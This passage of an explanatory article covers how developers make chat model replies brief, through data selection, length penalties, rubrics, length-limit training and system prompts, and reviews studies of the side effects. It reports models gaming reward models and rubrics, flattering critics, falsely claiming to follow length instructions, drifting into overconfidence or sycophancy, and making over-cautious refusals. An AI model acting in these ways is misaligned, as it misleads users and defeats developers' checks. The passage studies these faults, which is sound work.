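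In the games GPT-4.5 won, judges picked it as the human over a real person who was also a natural speaker. Passing the test therefore shows that a model fits how judges expect a person to sound in five minutes of small talk, but not that it would fit their expectations of an assistant.

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, looked at what users prefer. Their measure of human-like tone, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said":

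$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

Here $s$ is the first 300 characters of the text. "Hello!" gets a positive score because a person is more likely than an object to say it, while computer code gets a negative score. Human annotators' labels of texts as human-like or not broadly agreed with the scores. Texts with high scores contained more pronouns, especially "I", and more expressions of warmth.

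Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples, including five collections of preference data. They found that users generally preferred the less human-like of two answers to the same prompt. Asked for the capital of Malawi, a strongly human-like answer in their example is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe," while the plain version just names the city. In a smaller user study, people said phrases like "happy to help" made answers wordier and less informative. They also found it misleading when a model claimed experiences it could not have had, such as imagining the feeling of sun on skin.

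Length may explain part of the preference for a less human-like tone. Texts with that tone also tended to be longer, and raters in such datasets slightly favour longer answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt controls for the prompt but not for length. Comments from the user study are stronger evidence against this explanation, because people objected that the pleasantries took up space.

Cheng and colleagues also used the scores to choose training pairs for DPO, which made the model's tone less human-like without hurting its performance. Annotators preferred its answers because they were denser with information and truer to what a model is. The researchers also wanted to reduce the human-like tone because it was associated with warmth and social closeness, which other work links to misplaced trust.

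Users' complaints about unneeded pleasantries and invented experiences are about violations of Grice's maxims of quantity and quality, respectively. Neither complaint applies to other human habits such as contractions, plain words or well-timed questions. Users can expect a model to speak as competently as a good human speaker without wanting it to pretend to be human.

The preference is also an average over conversations in which people mostly wanted something done, and "How are you doing today?" is a different kind of request. Among the replies that Cheng and colleagues collected from earlier research, one stiffly states that the speaker is an AI and has no feelings, and another falsely claims that the speaker is spending time with its four sisters. The TechRadar writer who asked ChatGPT nearly the same question preferred a joke about the week in AI, which was friendly and made no false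 claim about having a family.

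## How do developers train a model to be brief and direct?

The companies behind the most widely used chat models publish little about how they make replies shorter and more direct. OpenAI's notes for 2026 describe how the company wanted several ChatGPT models to sound after an update. The only method they mention is a new system prompt, which OpenAI used for the January change to GPT-5.2 Instant. Outsiders know more about models from developers that release the weights, such as NVIDIA, Mistral and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and about small models that academics have trained.

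### Choosing the answers to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, so briefer examples should lead to briefer answers. Developers can write brief examples, select them from existing text, or have another model shorten old examples.

A small set of training examples is enough to change a model's style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, without RLHF. People judged its replies to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. Adding 30 example conversations greatly improved how the model handled conversations of several turns.

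LIMA's examples were fairly long, though. The researchers discarded Stack Exchange answers of under 1,200 characters, and the average answer in the finished set had about 685 tokens. In many of the answers they wrote themselves, they acknowledged the question before answering it, because early tests suggested that a consistent format like this improved performance. A thousand examples can therefore teach a model a roundabout style as easily as a direct one.

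Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, offered an explanation for why so little data is enough. They took replies from the chat version of Llama 2 and checked, at every position, which tokens the base model ranked highest after the same words. The two models ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time, and 92.2% of the chat model's tokens were among the base model's top three. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However", "Remember" and the "Here" of "Here are some". The models differed most at the start of a reply.

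These percentages make the change look smaller than it is, because the base model was continuing the chat model's own words. After "Remember", almost any model will write a reminder, even a model that would never have written "Remember" itself. A single changed token can add a paragraph, so training that makes a few such openings less likely could remove a lot of text.

Lin and colleagues then changed the style of base models without training them. Their method, URIAL, puts a system prompt and three example answers before each question. With strong base models, it matched or beat versions trained with fine-tuning or RLHF. The example answers affirmed the question, gave some background, listed items in detail and finished with a summary and a caution. The researchers chose this style because they had noticed that people often disliked plainer answers, even correct ones. URIAL is good evidence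 that a prompt can set a model's style, though developers have since tried to move away from the style it used.

Training a model to copy another model's answers also changes its style faster than its accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. They then compared these models' replies with ChatGPT's replies to the same prompts. The last column of this table compares two ChatGPT replies to each prompt, which gives roughly the highest score an imitator could get.

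| | Before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | -0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models had fully picked up ChatGPT's confident tone by 20 million tokens of training data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. Style may explain part of that fall, because the test gives credit only for an exact match, and a correct name inside a chatty sentence could count as wrong. When Gudibande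 and colleagues instead trained the model on about 6,000 questions with answers of a few words, its score rose to 22.

### Is it only style that changes?

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that a model learns almost everything before post-training. If they were right, a developer could change a model's manner without worrying about its abilities. Later experiments complicate that conclusion. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. Models trained on the specialized examples did far better on that task, so they had needed to learn more than a general chat style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) gave base models only the shallow part of what post-training teaches. This was enough to make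 their answers safe and inoffensive, but they still did worse than fully trained models at mathematics and at avoiding common falsehoods.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the question by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They looked for the shortest program that would bring a model to a given level of performance, counting any training data or changed weights as part of the program. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for a strong result. However, getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, a far shorter program reached the same level.

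The pretrained model already has the ability in some form, as Zhou and colleagues claimed, but post-training does a great deal to make it usable, which is closer to Lambert's view. None of these papers disputes that a little data can change a model's style, but it is still unclear what else changes with it.

Two recent technical reports describe this problem. Mistral, a French developer, tried adding long written-out reasoning to the fine-tuning data for its Ministral 3 chat models. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that this improved scores in science and mathematics but also produced replies full of internal monologue and backtracking, which Mistral considered unnatural in a general chat model. NVIDIA had a similar problem with Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a small model for voice assistants and game characters that it built on Google's Gemma 4. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026),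 fine-tuning on answers from a variety of other models made Bolt better at using tools but worse at conversation and more verbose. NVIDIA dropped supervised fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning. LIMA's examples also came from varied sources, but Zhou and colleagues had taken care to give them a uniform style.

Developers can also choose concise data much earlier. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* describes small models that DatologyAI trained to answer questions about images, using data selected to be concise and correct. The models wrote about 30 tokens per reply, compared with 1,284 for Qwen3.5-4B, and the largest was almost as accurate as Qwen (69.1% against 70.4%). Most of the difference in length is probably because Qwen writes out its reasoning. A fairer comparison is with a model of the same size that DatologyAI trained on the unselected data. Selection raised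 accuracy by 14.2 percentage points and, judging by the costs in the report, cut the length of replies nearly in half. The result is impressive, but it comes from a company that sells data selection, and many questions about images need only a word or two in reply.

### Putting a price on length

When answers grow during reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract something from the reward for every word:

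$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,|y|$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $|y|$ is the number of words and $\lambda$ is the length penalty per word. The difficulty is in choosing $\lambda$. Suppose a reward model gives these scores to two answers about who wrote *1984* and two replies to a request for a travel plan:

| Answer | Words | Score without penalty | With $\lambda = 0.005$ | With $\lambda = 0.06$ |
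|---|---|---|---|---|
| "George Orwell" | 2 | 2.0 | 1.99 | 1.88 |
| The name, with the book's genre and date | 10 | 2.4 | 2.35 | 1.80 |
| Bare outline of a trip | 100 | 1.0 | 0.50 | -5 |
| Full travel plan | 400 | 4.0 | 2.00 | -20 |

The longer answer about Orwell leads the short one by 0.4 points, about what a reward model learns when raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. It has eight extra words, so the short answer wins only if the penalty per word, $\lambda$, is above 0.4/8, or 0.05. The full travel plan leads its shorter version by 3 points, which corresponds to 95% of raters preferring it, and has 300 extra words, so it wins only if $\lambda$ is below 3/300, or 0.01. No value of $\lambda$ meets both conditions, so any penalty high enough to favor the short Orwell answer also favors the shorter travel plan.

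One way around this is to compare each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model usually writes several (NVIDIA used eight). A simple version gives each answer a brevity score between 0 and 1:

$$e_i = \frac{L_{\max} - L_i}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

$L_i$ is the length of answer $i$, and $L_{\max}$ and $L_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest lengths in the group. Answers of 2, 6 and 10 words about Orwell would score 1, 0.5 and 0. Travel plans of 300, 400 and 500 words would get the same scores. Because each answer is scored relative to others in its group, the developer no longer needs to know how long a good answer should be.

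*OmniVChat* (2026), which trains models for conversation with sound and video, uses a relative score of this kind and keeps it separate from its other rewards. Correctness is worth up to 1 point, correct format and suitable style up to 0.5 each, and efficiency only up to 0.1. If correctness has five equally weighted criteria, a reply that leaves one out loses 0.2 points, twice the most it could gain by being brief. Separate scores also let the developer see which one is rising. An ordinary reward model combines them into a single number, although Fein and colleagues showed that developers can sometimes later remove the part that tracks verbosity.

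The relative score has its own weakness. The shortest answer in a group always gets the full bonus, even when all the answers are already short enough, so the pressure to shorten them never stops. NVIDIA applied relative penalties to both Bolt's reasoning and its final answers, and turned off a filter that normally excludes answers over the length limit from training. These steps brought verbosity under control. NVIDIA reports that repeatedly tightening and loosening them during training improved accuracy while keeping verbosity low, but it gives no figures for the effect of this cycle.

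While training Kimi K2, Moonshot AI set a maximum number of tokens for each answer based on the type of task. It cut off and penalized any answer that went over. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) credits this method with making the model concise across all kinds of tasks. The limit can be higher for a travel plan than for a factual question, but it doesn't discourage padding in answers that stay within it. If the limit for factual questions were 200 tokens, for example, a model could answer "George Orwell" and add 190 tokens about dystopias without being penalized.

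### Adding length to DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty, but Park and colleagues found a way to include one. They start from the RLHF objective with a deduction of $\alpha$ for each token, and then follow the same steps that produced DPO. The probability that the chosen answer $A$ beats the rejected answer $B$ becomes

$$\sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|A| - |B|\big)\right)$$

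Only the last term is new. It is positive when the chosen answer is longer, but it doesn't reward length. During training, it accounts for part of the judge's choice, which leaves the model less to learn from the pair.

If the chosen answer in a pair is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the last term of the formula is 1. Before training, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same, so the first two terms are zero, and the formula gives the chosen answer a 73% chance of winning. The strength of the training signal is one minus that probability, or 0.27, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, its chance of winning is 27% and the signal is 0.73, so the model learns almost three times as much from a short winner as from a long one.

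Park and colleagues reported that adjusting for length in DPO stopped answers from growing out of control and kept the improvement in quality. Choosing how heavily to penalize length is still difficult because $\alpha$, like $\lambda$, is the same for every prompt. The adjustment also doesn't guarantee short answers, as Lambert's Tülu 3 example showed for a different version of the method.

### Writing the standard down

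A developer can describe good style in a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of relying on a reward model to infer it from thousands of votes. During training, an LLM judge checks or compares answers against the rubric. Moonshot AI used rubrics to train Kimi K2 on tasks with no single correct answer, such as creative writing. K2 wrote several answers to each prompt, and another copy of K2, acting as a critic, compared them in pairs. To keep the critic's judgement accurate, Moonshot continued to train it on tasks whose answers a program could check.

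*Kimi K2 Technical Report* prints the rubrics, which makes it one of the few detailed public accounts of style training for a large chat model. Three core criteria applied to general conversation:

- **Clarity and relevance:** the reply should be succinct but fully address what the user wants. It should avoid long lists unless the task needs them, and give one clear answer when the user asks for a choice.
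- **Conversational fluency and engagement:** the reply should carry the conversation forward with relevant observations, use follow-up questions judiciously, and suit its tone to the occasion.
- **Objective and grounded interaction:** the reply should deal with the substance of the request. It should not flatter the user or comment on how unusual the question is.

Moonshot added two prohibitions to stop K2 from finding easy ways to get favorable judgments from the critic. A reply must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good reply. For example, an answer to the question about rice might read, "Great question! It's interesting that you ask about freezing and not refrigerating. Yes, you can freeze it. This covers everything you need to know." The prohibitions rule out the first and last sentences, and the third core criterion counts against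 the second, which leaves only "Yes, you can freeze it."

The core criteria can conflict, since an extra observation may help the conversation along but make the reply less succinct. Moonshot left the critic to balance them. Moonshot's account of the rubrics does not compare K2 with and without them, so it does not show how much they achieved. Moonshot warns that they may have made K2 sound too certain, because they discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong". Neither of the two published prohibitions mentions hedging, so the critic may have applied other rules that Moonshot did not publish.

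Rubrics can also make answers longer, depending on how people write them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked a model whose answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778 during training. Longer answers tended to meet more of the criteria that require something to be present, such as a mention of a side effect, but did no better or worse on criteria that require something to be absent. This is a correlation, but the likely reason is that covering more items takes more words. If a rubric for the rice question gave a point each for cooling, freezing, reheating and the toxin, the plain 17-word answer would get three points and the 41-word warm one would get four. Each item added to the rubric would reward another sentence, whether or not the cook needed it.

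*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that answers to legal and financial questions grew during training from around 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, close to the maximum allowed. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers reached that limit. Answers grew longer with every judge the researchers tried, which suggests that the cause was not one judge's bias toward long answers. Training had no effective KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, and the researchers could not tell how much of the extra text was useful.

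*Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes adding criteria for what an answer should leave out. One rubric credits the units, or small pieces, of an answer that contain requested material. A model then examines the uncredited units and writes rules against any faults it finds, each in the form "A unit should not ...". A judge can check a rule like "should not repeat an earlier unit" without knowing the subject. Requested material never counts as off-topic, even if the first rubric omits it. Both rubrics are necessary because an empty reply would break none of the second rubric's rules.

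### Training models to obey a length limit

All of these methods require the developer to decide in advance how long answers should be. Developers can instead train the model to write at whatever length the prompt requests. Some training prompts include a limit, such as "in no more than 50 words", and a program counts the words and rewards the answers that comply. Moonshot did this for K2 with instructions about length and style that code could verify, and used an LLM judge for less definite instructions. It added a separate check for false claims of following an instruction, such as the heading "In 50 words" above a 90-word answer.

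A word count is easy to compute and hard to game, but it doesn't show whether the right 50 words are left. Most people also don't give a number, but ask for something "brief" or say that they are driving. NVIDIA's test for such requests covers personal assistants, customer service and questions about a passage. An answer scores well for conciseness if it is no longer than a human-written reply, and an LLM judge separately scores its quality. The human reply serves the same purpose as the sufficient answers that Borisov and colleagues wrote for YapBench, but the added quality score prevents a model from getting full marks by writing nothing.

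Bolt scored 82.5 out of 100 on the combined measure, compared with 80.0 for the Gemma model that NVIDIA started from and 75.4 for Qwen3.5-4B. The improvement over Gemma is small, and NVIDIA designed both the test and the model. On EQ-Bench, which measures emotional understanding, Bolt scored slightly lower than Gemma (39.4 against 41.2). But across 21 benchmarks Bolt wrote the fewest tokens on average and had the highest average score, so its brevity doesn't seem to have come with a general loss of ability.

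### Changing the style without retraining

A system prompt can immediately change the length, order, layout and tone of replies, and the developer can undo the change just as quickly. Bolt's *conversational_mode* switch only adds an instruction to be concise and avoid heavy formatting, which makes replies easier to listen to. NVIDIA used its brevity test to choose the wording. If the business running the model already has a system prompt, the instruction goes after it.

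A system prompt can't give a model knowledge or skills it lacks, and its effect depends on how well the model follows instructions. All four models in NVIDIA's brevity test were asked for concise answers, yet their combined scores ranged from 73.6 to 82.5. Developers also have to write the prompt before they know what users will ask, so it can describe the style only in general terms. For example, "Be concise" doesn't specify whether the warning about the toxin is padding.

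The verbosity setting in OpenAI's API is a coarser control. It lets an outside developer choose a level instead of writing an instruction, and a program can change the level for each request. A travel company could use low for "What time is my flight?" and high for an itinerary, instead of applying one setting to both. Hidden reasoning has a separate setting, and *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports that raising it from medium to high produces 1.6 times as many output tokens. Neither setting gives the model information about which details a particular traveller already knows.

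ChatGPT's tone presets give ordinary users a similar choice. They are meant to change the style of an answer without changing its facts, although the two tend to change together. A preset also stays on when the subject changes, so someone who chose the Efficient style to avoid long answers about recipes will still have it on when she asks what her biopsy result means, unless she changes the setting or asks for more detail.

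## What can go wrong when answers are made shorter?

A length penalty or an instruction to be brief applies to every word in a reply, useful or not. Suppose someone asks, "I left some cooked rice overnight. Reheating kills everything, so can I still freeze it?" A model might reply:

> Thanks for asking! Leftover rice puzzles a lot of people. No, throw it out, because reheating does not destroy the toxin that bacteria can leave. If it was in the fridge, you can still freeze it.

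The first ten words are filler. The 11 words from "because" onwards are a correction, which may keep the person from repeating the mistake. The last 11 words are a caveat, and they reverse the answer for anyone who had put the rice in the fridge. Cutting any one of these shortens the reply by about the same amount, so a length penalty alone does not favour removing the filler first, and the rest of the reward determines which words are cut.

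### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

A reward model usually has several biases. It may favour long answers, but also confident, flattering or heavily formatted ones. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting only one of these biases can make another worse, which is the effect named in the title. Training still favours whatever scores highly, and once longer answers no longer score better, exploiting one of the remaining biases may be the easiest way to raise the score.

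The reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used in their experiment has many biases. They cite an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026) that tested 17 features and found that the reward model favoured ten that a stronger judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, an invented quotation from a named official and made-up supporting details.

Models penalized for length are likely to sound more confident, because admitting doubt takes words. Zhang and colleagues found that models write more when they are unsure, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models give lower scores to answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Under the strongest penalty in the new experiment, that phrase, at about 12 tokens, would lower an answer's score by another 0.96 points. If two answers were otherwise tied, the Bradley-Terry formula would then give the one without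 the phrase a 72% chance of winning.

### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to further train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The model wrote four answers of up to 256 tokens to each prompt, and the researchers took $\lambda$ points off an answer's reward for every 100 tokens. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting with different random seeds, so that the result would not depend on one unusual run.

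They then gave all 12 models two knowledge tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. TriviaQA asks general-knowledge questions without answer options, and the models also had to state the probability that each answer was right.

| | Before this training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
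| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Share of right answers that the model dropped when a user objected | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Training without a length penalty barely changed trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty must have caused the later changes. At the strongest setting, replies were 17% shorter than without a penalty, and the models answered about a quarter fewer trivia questions correctly. A developer who checked only reply length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

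The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 percentage points to 43. Most of that growth came from the fall in accuracy, since confidence rose by only 4 points. The models' stated confidence therefore became a poorer guide to which answers to trust. Users may also miss the errors. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by Hosking and colleagues (2024) in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text.

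The reason accuracy fell is less clear. Trivia answers are only a few words long, so the penalty can't have lowered accuracy simply by cutting facts from long replies. Lamparth and colleagues think the pressure to score well shifted from length to confidence, but they did not directly test whether confidence now earned more reward. They also did not count how often the models declined to answer, though they think more refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

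The milder penalty did much less harm. It brought replies down to 188 tokens, close to their length before training, and the drop in trivia accuracy to 0.52 was within the margin of error. Removing the length that RLHF adds may be safer than making replies much shorter than they were before training, though three settings are too few to establish that.

The experiment used one small model, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one form of penalty, which deducted the same amount for every token. A single LLM judge marked the trivia answers. Each setting had only four runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, and the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the strongest setting runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Other methods, such as the relative penalties that NVIDIA used for Bolt, may avoid the problem.

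The substitute can also be excessive caution. Lamparth and colleagues point to an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Answers again got worse late in training, but the new fault was over-cautious refusals, which a developer checking only for overconfidence would have missed.

### Why a fixed test set cannot reveal the problem

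Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers to see whether it still ranks the better answer first and whether its scores still rise with length. But training then changes what the chat model writes, and the new answers may differ greatly from those in the set.

Suppose a chat model gives three kinds of answer to hard questions, and a reward model scores all three equally. The hedged answers lose points for their doubt but gain them back for their length. A length penalty then takes one point off the hedged answers. If $\beta$ is 1, the best solution to the RLHF objective makes each shorter kind of answer $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely relative to the hedged kind. The penalty has these effects on two chat models that start with different habits:

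| | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but hedged | 60% | 36% | 60% | 36% |
| Right and plain | 35% | 56% | 5% | 8% |
| Wrong but confident | 5% | 8% | 35% | 56% |

Both models now hedge less and write shorter answers. Model A has become more direct and slightly less accurate, while model B is wrong most of the time. The reward model and the penalty are the same in both cases, so any score on a fixed set of answers is also the same. The developer can't use that score to predict which chat model training will produce.

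Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They constructed four cases that differ only in the starting chat model. One ends in a real improvement, one in an improvement with a side effect, one in substitution, and one in overcorrection, where quality falls without any other unwanted habit changing. All four cases give identical measurements on the fixed test set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. Adding more test answers of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

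Another weakness of tests that only rank answers is that they ignore the size of the scores. A correction that halves every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$, which keeps the chat model closer to its starting point.

The researchers also re-tested a correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the difference. Across all the answers to a set of general questions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 in five reward models. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to the same question, which is closer to what happens in training. But among these answers, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers. On school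 mathematics problems, the share of correct picks by one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The correction that Fein and colleagues had proposed did better. On the general questions, it weakened the link with length in all five models. It improved the chosen answers for four models but made them worse for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so this comparison isn't independent, but the result for the fifth model counts against their own method.

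### What to measure instead

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing how a correction to the reward affects the chat model's answers. A developer would train the model briefly with the corrected reward, or use that reward to choose among many answers, and do the same with the uncorrected reward. The developer would compare the two sets of answers for accuracy and for habits that the correction did not target. For a length penalty, those habits should include at least confidence and sycophancy. Because the outcome depends on the starting model, they recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models.

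A review of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Five, including work by Singhal and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Fein and colleagues, showed quality falling in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better answers after training but did not report the necessary information about side effects, and the remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the resulting answers. Most of the corrections may have worked, but the published results are not enough to show it.

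Even the recommended test covers only the habits on the developer's list. A developer who measured confidence and sycophancy could still miss an increase in refusals, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. The test also needs an independent measure of quality, such as an answer key, which is available for trivia questions but not for advice about a job offer.

### Shorter replies and agreement

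Sycophancy is a possible risk of shorter answers because agreeing with someone can take fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this connection in 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers described a personal conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. In every post used, other Reddit users had decided that the writer was at fault. Replies that an LLM judge classed as endorsing the writer's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters (about 20 words) shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and between posts.

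A penalty on length could therefore encourage models to side with the user. But the evidence is only a correlation, and it depends on how sycophancy is measured. When it was measured by the models' separate one-word verdicts on who was at fault, it had no reliable link with length. In the training experiment, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the model abandoned a right answer after a user objected. The model already did this 65% of the time before training, so it had limited room to get worse.

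Sycophancy can also accompany longer replies. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which training a model to exploit a reward for either sycophancy or verbosity increased both. Shortening replies might reduce sycophancy in a model like that. Developers can't assume that shortening replies will increase or decrease sycophancy, so they have to measure the effect.

### Asking for a short answer

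A system prompt that asks for short answers can make a model cut the wrong words, although it can't cause substitution through training because it changes no weights. For *Phare*, a set of safety tests from the AI-testing company Giskard, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satirical articles. Some system prompts told the model only to answer the user's questions, while others told it to answer briefly, with several wordings of each. Three LLM judges voted on whether each reply resisted the misinformation.

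Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%, when told to be brief. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won the elections. No country had such a plan, but answering the question seems to require naming one.

In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) argues that the models had no room to correct the question, since a rebuttal usually needs more explanation than a made-up answer. Lack of space is a plausible explanation but can't be the whole one, because "None, that story is satire" is only five words. The wrong answer that Le Jeune and colleagues print as an example is also long, naming Italy and inventing a confidential agreement between the French president and the Italian prime minister. An instruction to be brief may lead a model to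 answer the question as asked instead of checking whether it makes sense.

The models date from 2025 or earlier and had no separate reasoning stage, so current ones may do better. The tests covered English, French and Spanish, and each question was asked without an earlier conversation. The result concerns questions with false premises, so it doesn't show that a short answer to "Who wrote *1984*?" is less reliable than a long one. Dora recommends that developers check whether asking for short answers causes factual errors before doing so to save time or money. A simple precaution would be to tell the model always to correct a false premise, even if this makes the reply longer.

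Anthropic had a similar problem with a much newer model. In April 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.7, which it described as quite verbose, and added length limits to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The limits were 25 words between tool calls (steps such as editing a file or running a program) and 100 words for the final response unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) says that the company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

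After users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on 20 April the company withdrew the brevity instruction it had introduced four days earlier. It said the instruction had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. The instruction allowed longer final responses for tasks that needed more detail, but it made no such exception for text between tool calls. This text may have mattered more, because a model can use it as working notes on a long task. Anthropic did not say whether this was the cause.

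A 3% drop on one test is small, and Anthropic did not name the test. The episode still shows why the range of tests matters. Anthropic was right to check the model's work under the new prompt, but it missed the problem because it checked too few kinds of work. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model every time it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

OpenAI's withdrawal of an o4-mini update in June 2025 is weaker evidence. OpenAI meant the update to change the length of replies, and content flags then rose, which fits the theory of substitution. But if the update made replies longer, the extra text alone could have produced more flags. The episode does show the value of monitoring a deployed model for faults that have no obvious connection with the change.

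### Can answers be shorter and more accurate?

OpenAI reports that its answers became more accurate as they became more focused. According to OpenAI, the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol made factual errors in 68% fewer replies than GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts that required factual detail. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, the reduction was 62%.

This is evidence that answers can be made shorter without becoming less accurate, but it doesn't show that shortening them improved accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol is a different model from GPT-5.5 Instant, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to Sol's better use of the sources it finds. OpenAI ran the test itself, and no one has independently replicated it.

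The measure also favours shorter replies, because fewer claims give a model fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose each claim in a reply has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others. A reply with $n$ claims then has at least one error with probability

$$1 - 0.97^n$$

If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being wrong, a reply with ten claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error, and a reply with three has a 9% chance. Cutting seven claims would therefore make replies with errors about 67% less common, even though the model was no more reliable about any single fact. OpenAI gives neither the length of the replies in its test nor the error rate per claim, so readers can't tell how much of the reported improvement came from making fewer claims.

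Fewer false claims benefit the user, whatever the cause. But a count of errors doesn't include omissions. In OpenAI's bicycle example, the short reply left out the warning about rip currents, which would not have counted as a factual error. A test of whether a shorter style is safe would also have to check whether each reply contains the facts the user needs.

### Thinking at length and replying briefly

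Hidden reasoning makes it easier to keep short replies accurate, because a model can work through a problem at length and then show only the result. In the multiple-choice test, GPT-5's first replies were shortest when the researchers allowed the most reasoning. OpenAI now gives paying users a slider to set how much thought ChatGPT puts into an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has no hidden reasoning, so any working has to appear in the reply, where the length penalty applies.

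Cutting a model's reasoning is riskier than cutting its reply. Anthropic says output generally improves the longer a model thinks, and two of the three faults behind the complaints about Claude Code involved reasoning, not instructions to write shorter replies. In March the company lowered the default amount of thinking to reduce delays. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change in April. The other fault was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a session, so the model lost the record of why it had made its choices and repeated itself.

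Lamparth and colleagues cite a finding by Yuan and colleagues (2026) that a constant penalty on the length of reasoning during training made models perform worse. A developer who wants short replies can avoid this by applying the penalty only to the visible answer.

A model can reason at length and still leave out details the user needs. The reasoning often includes doubts and alternatives, and a brief reply may contain none of them. Asked whether leftover rice is safe to eat, a model could generate several hundred words of hidden reasoning about whether the rice had been in the fridge and then reply, "No, throw it out." Someone who had refrigerated the rice would throw away good food, without knowing that the reasoning had covered their situation.

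## Do people prefer short, plain answers?

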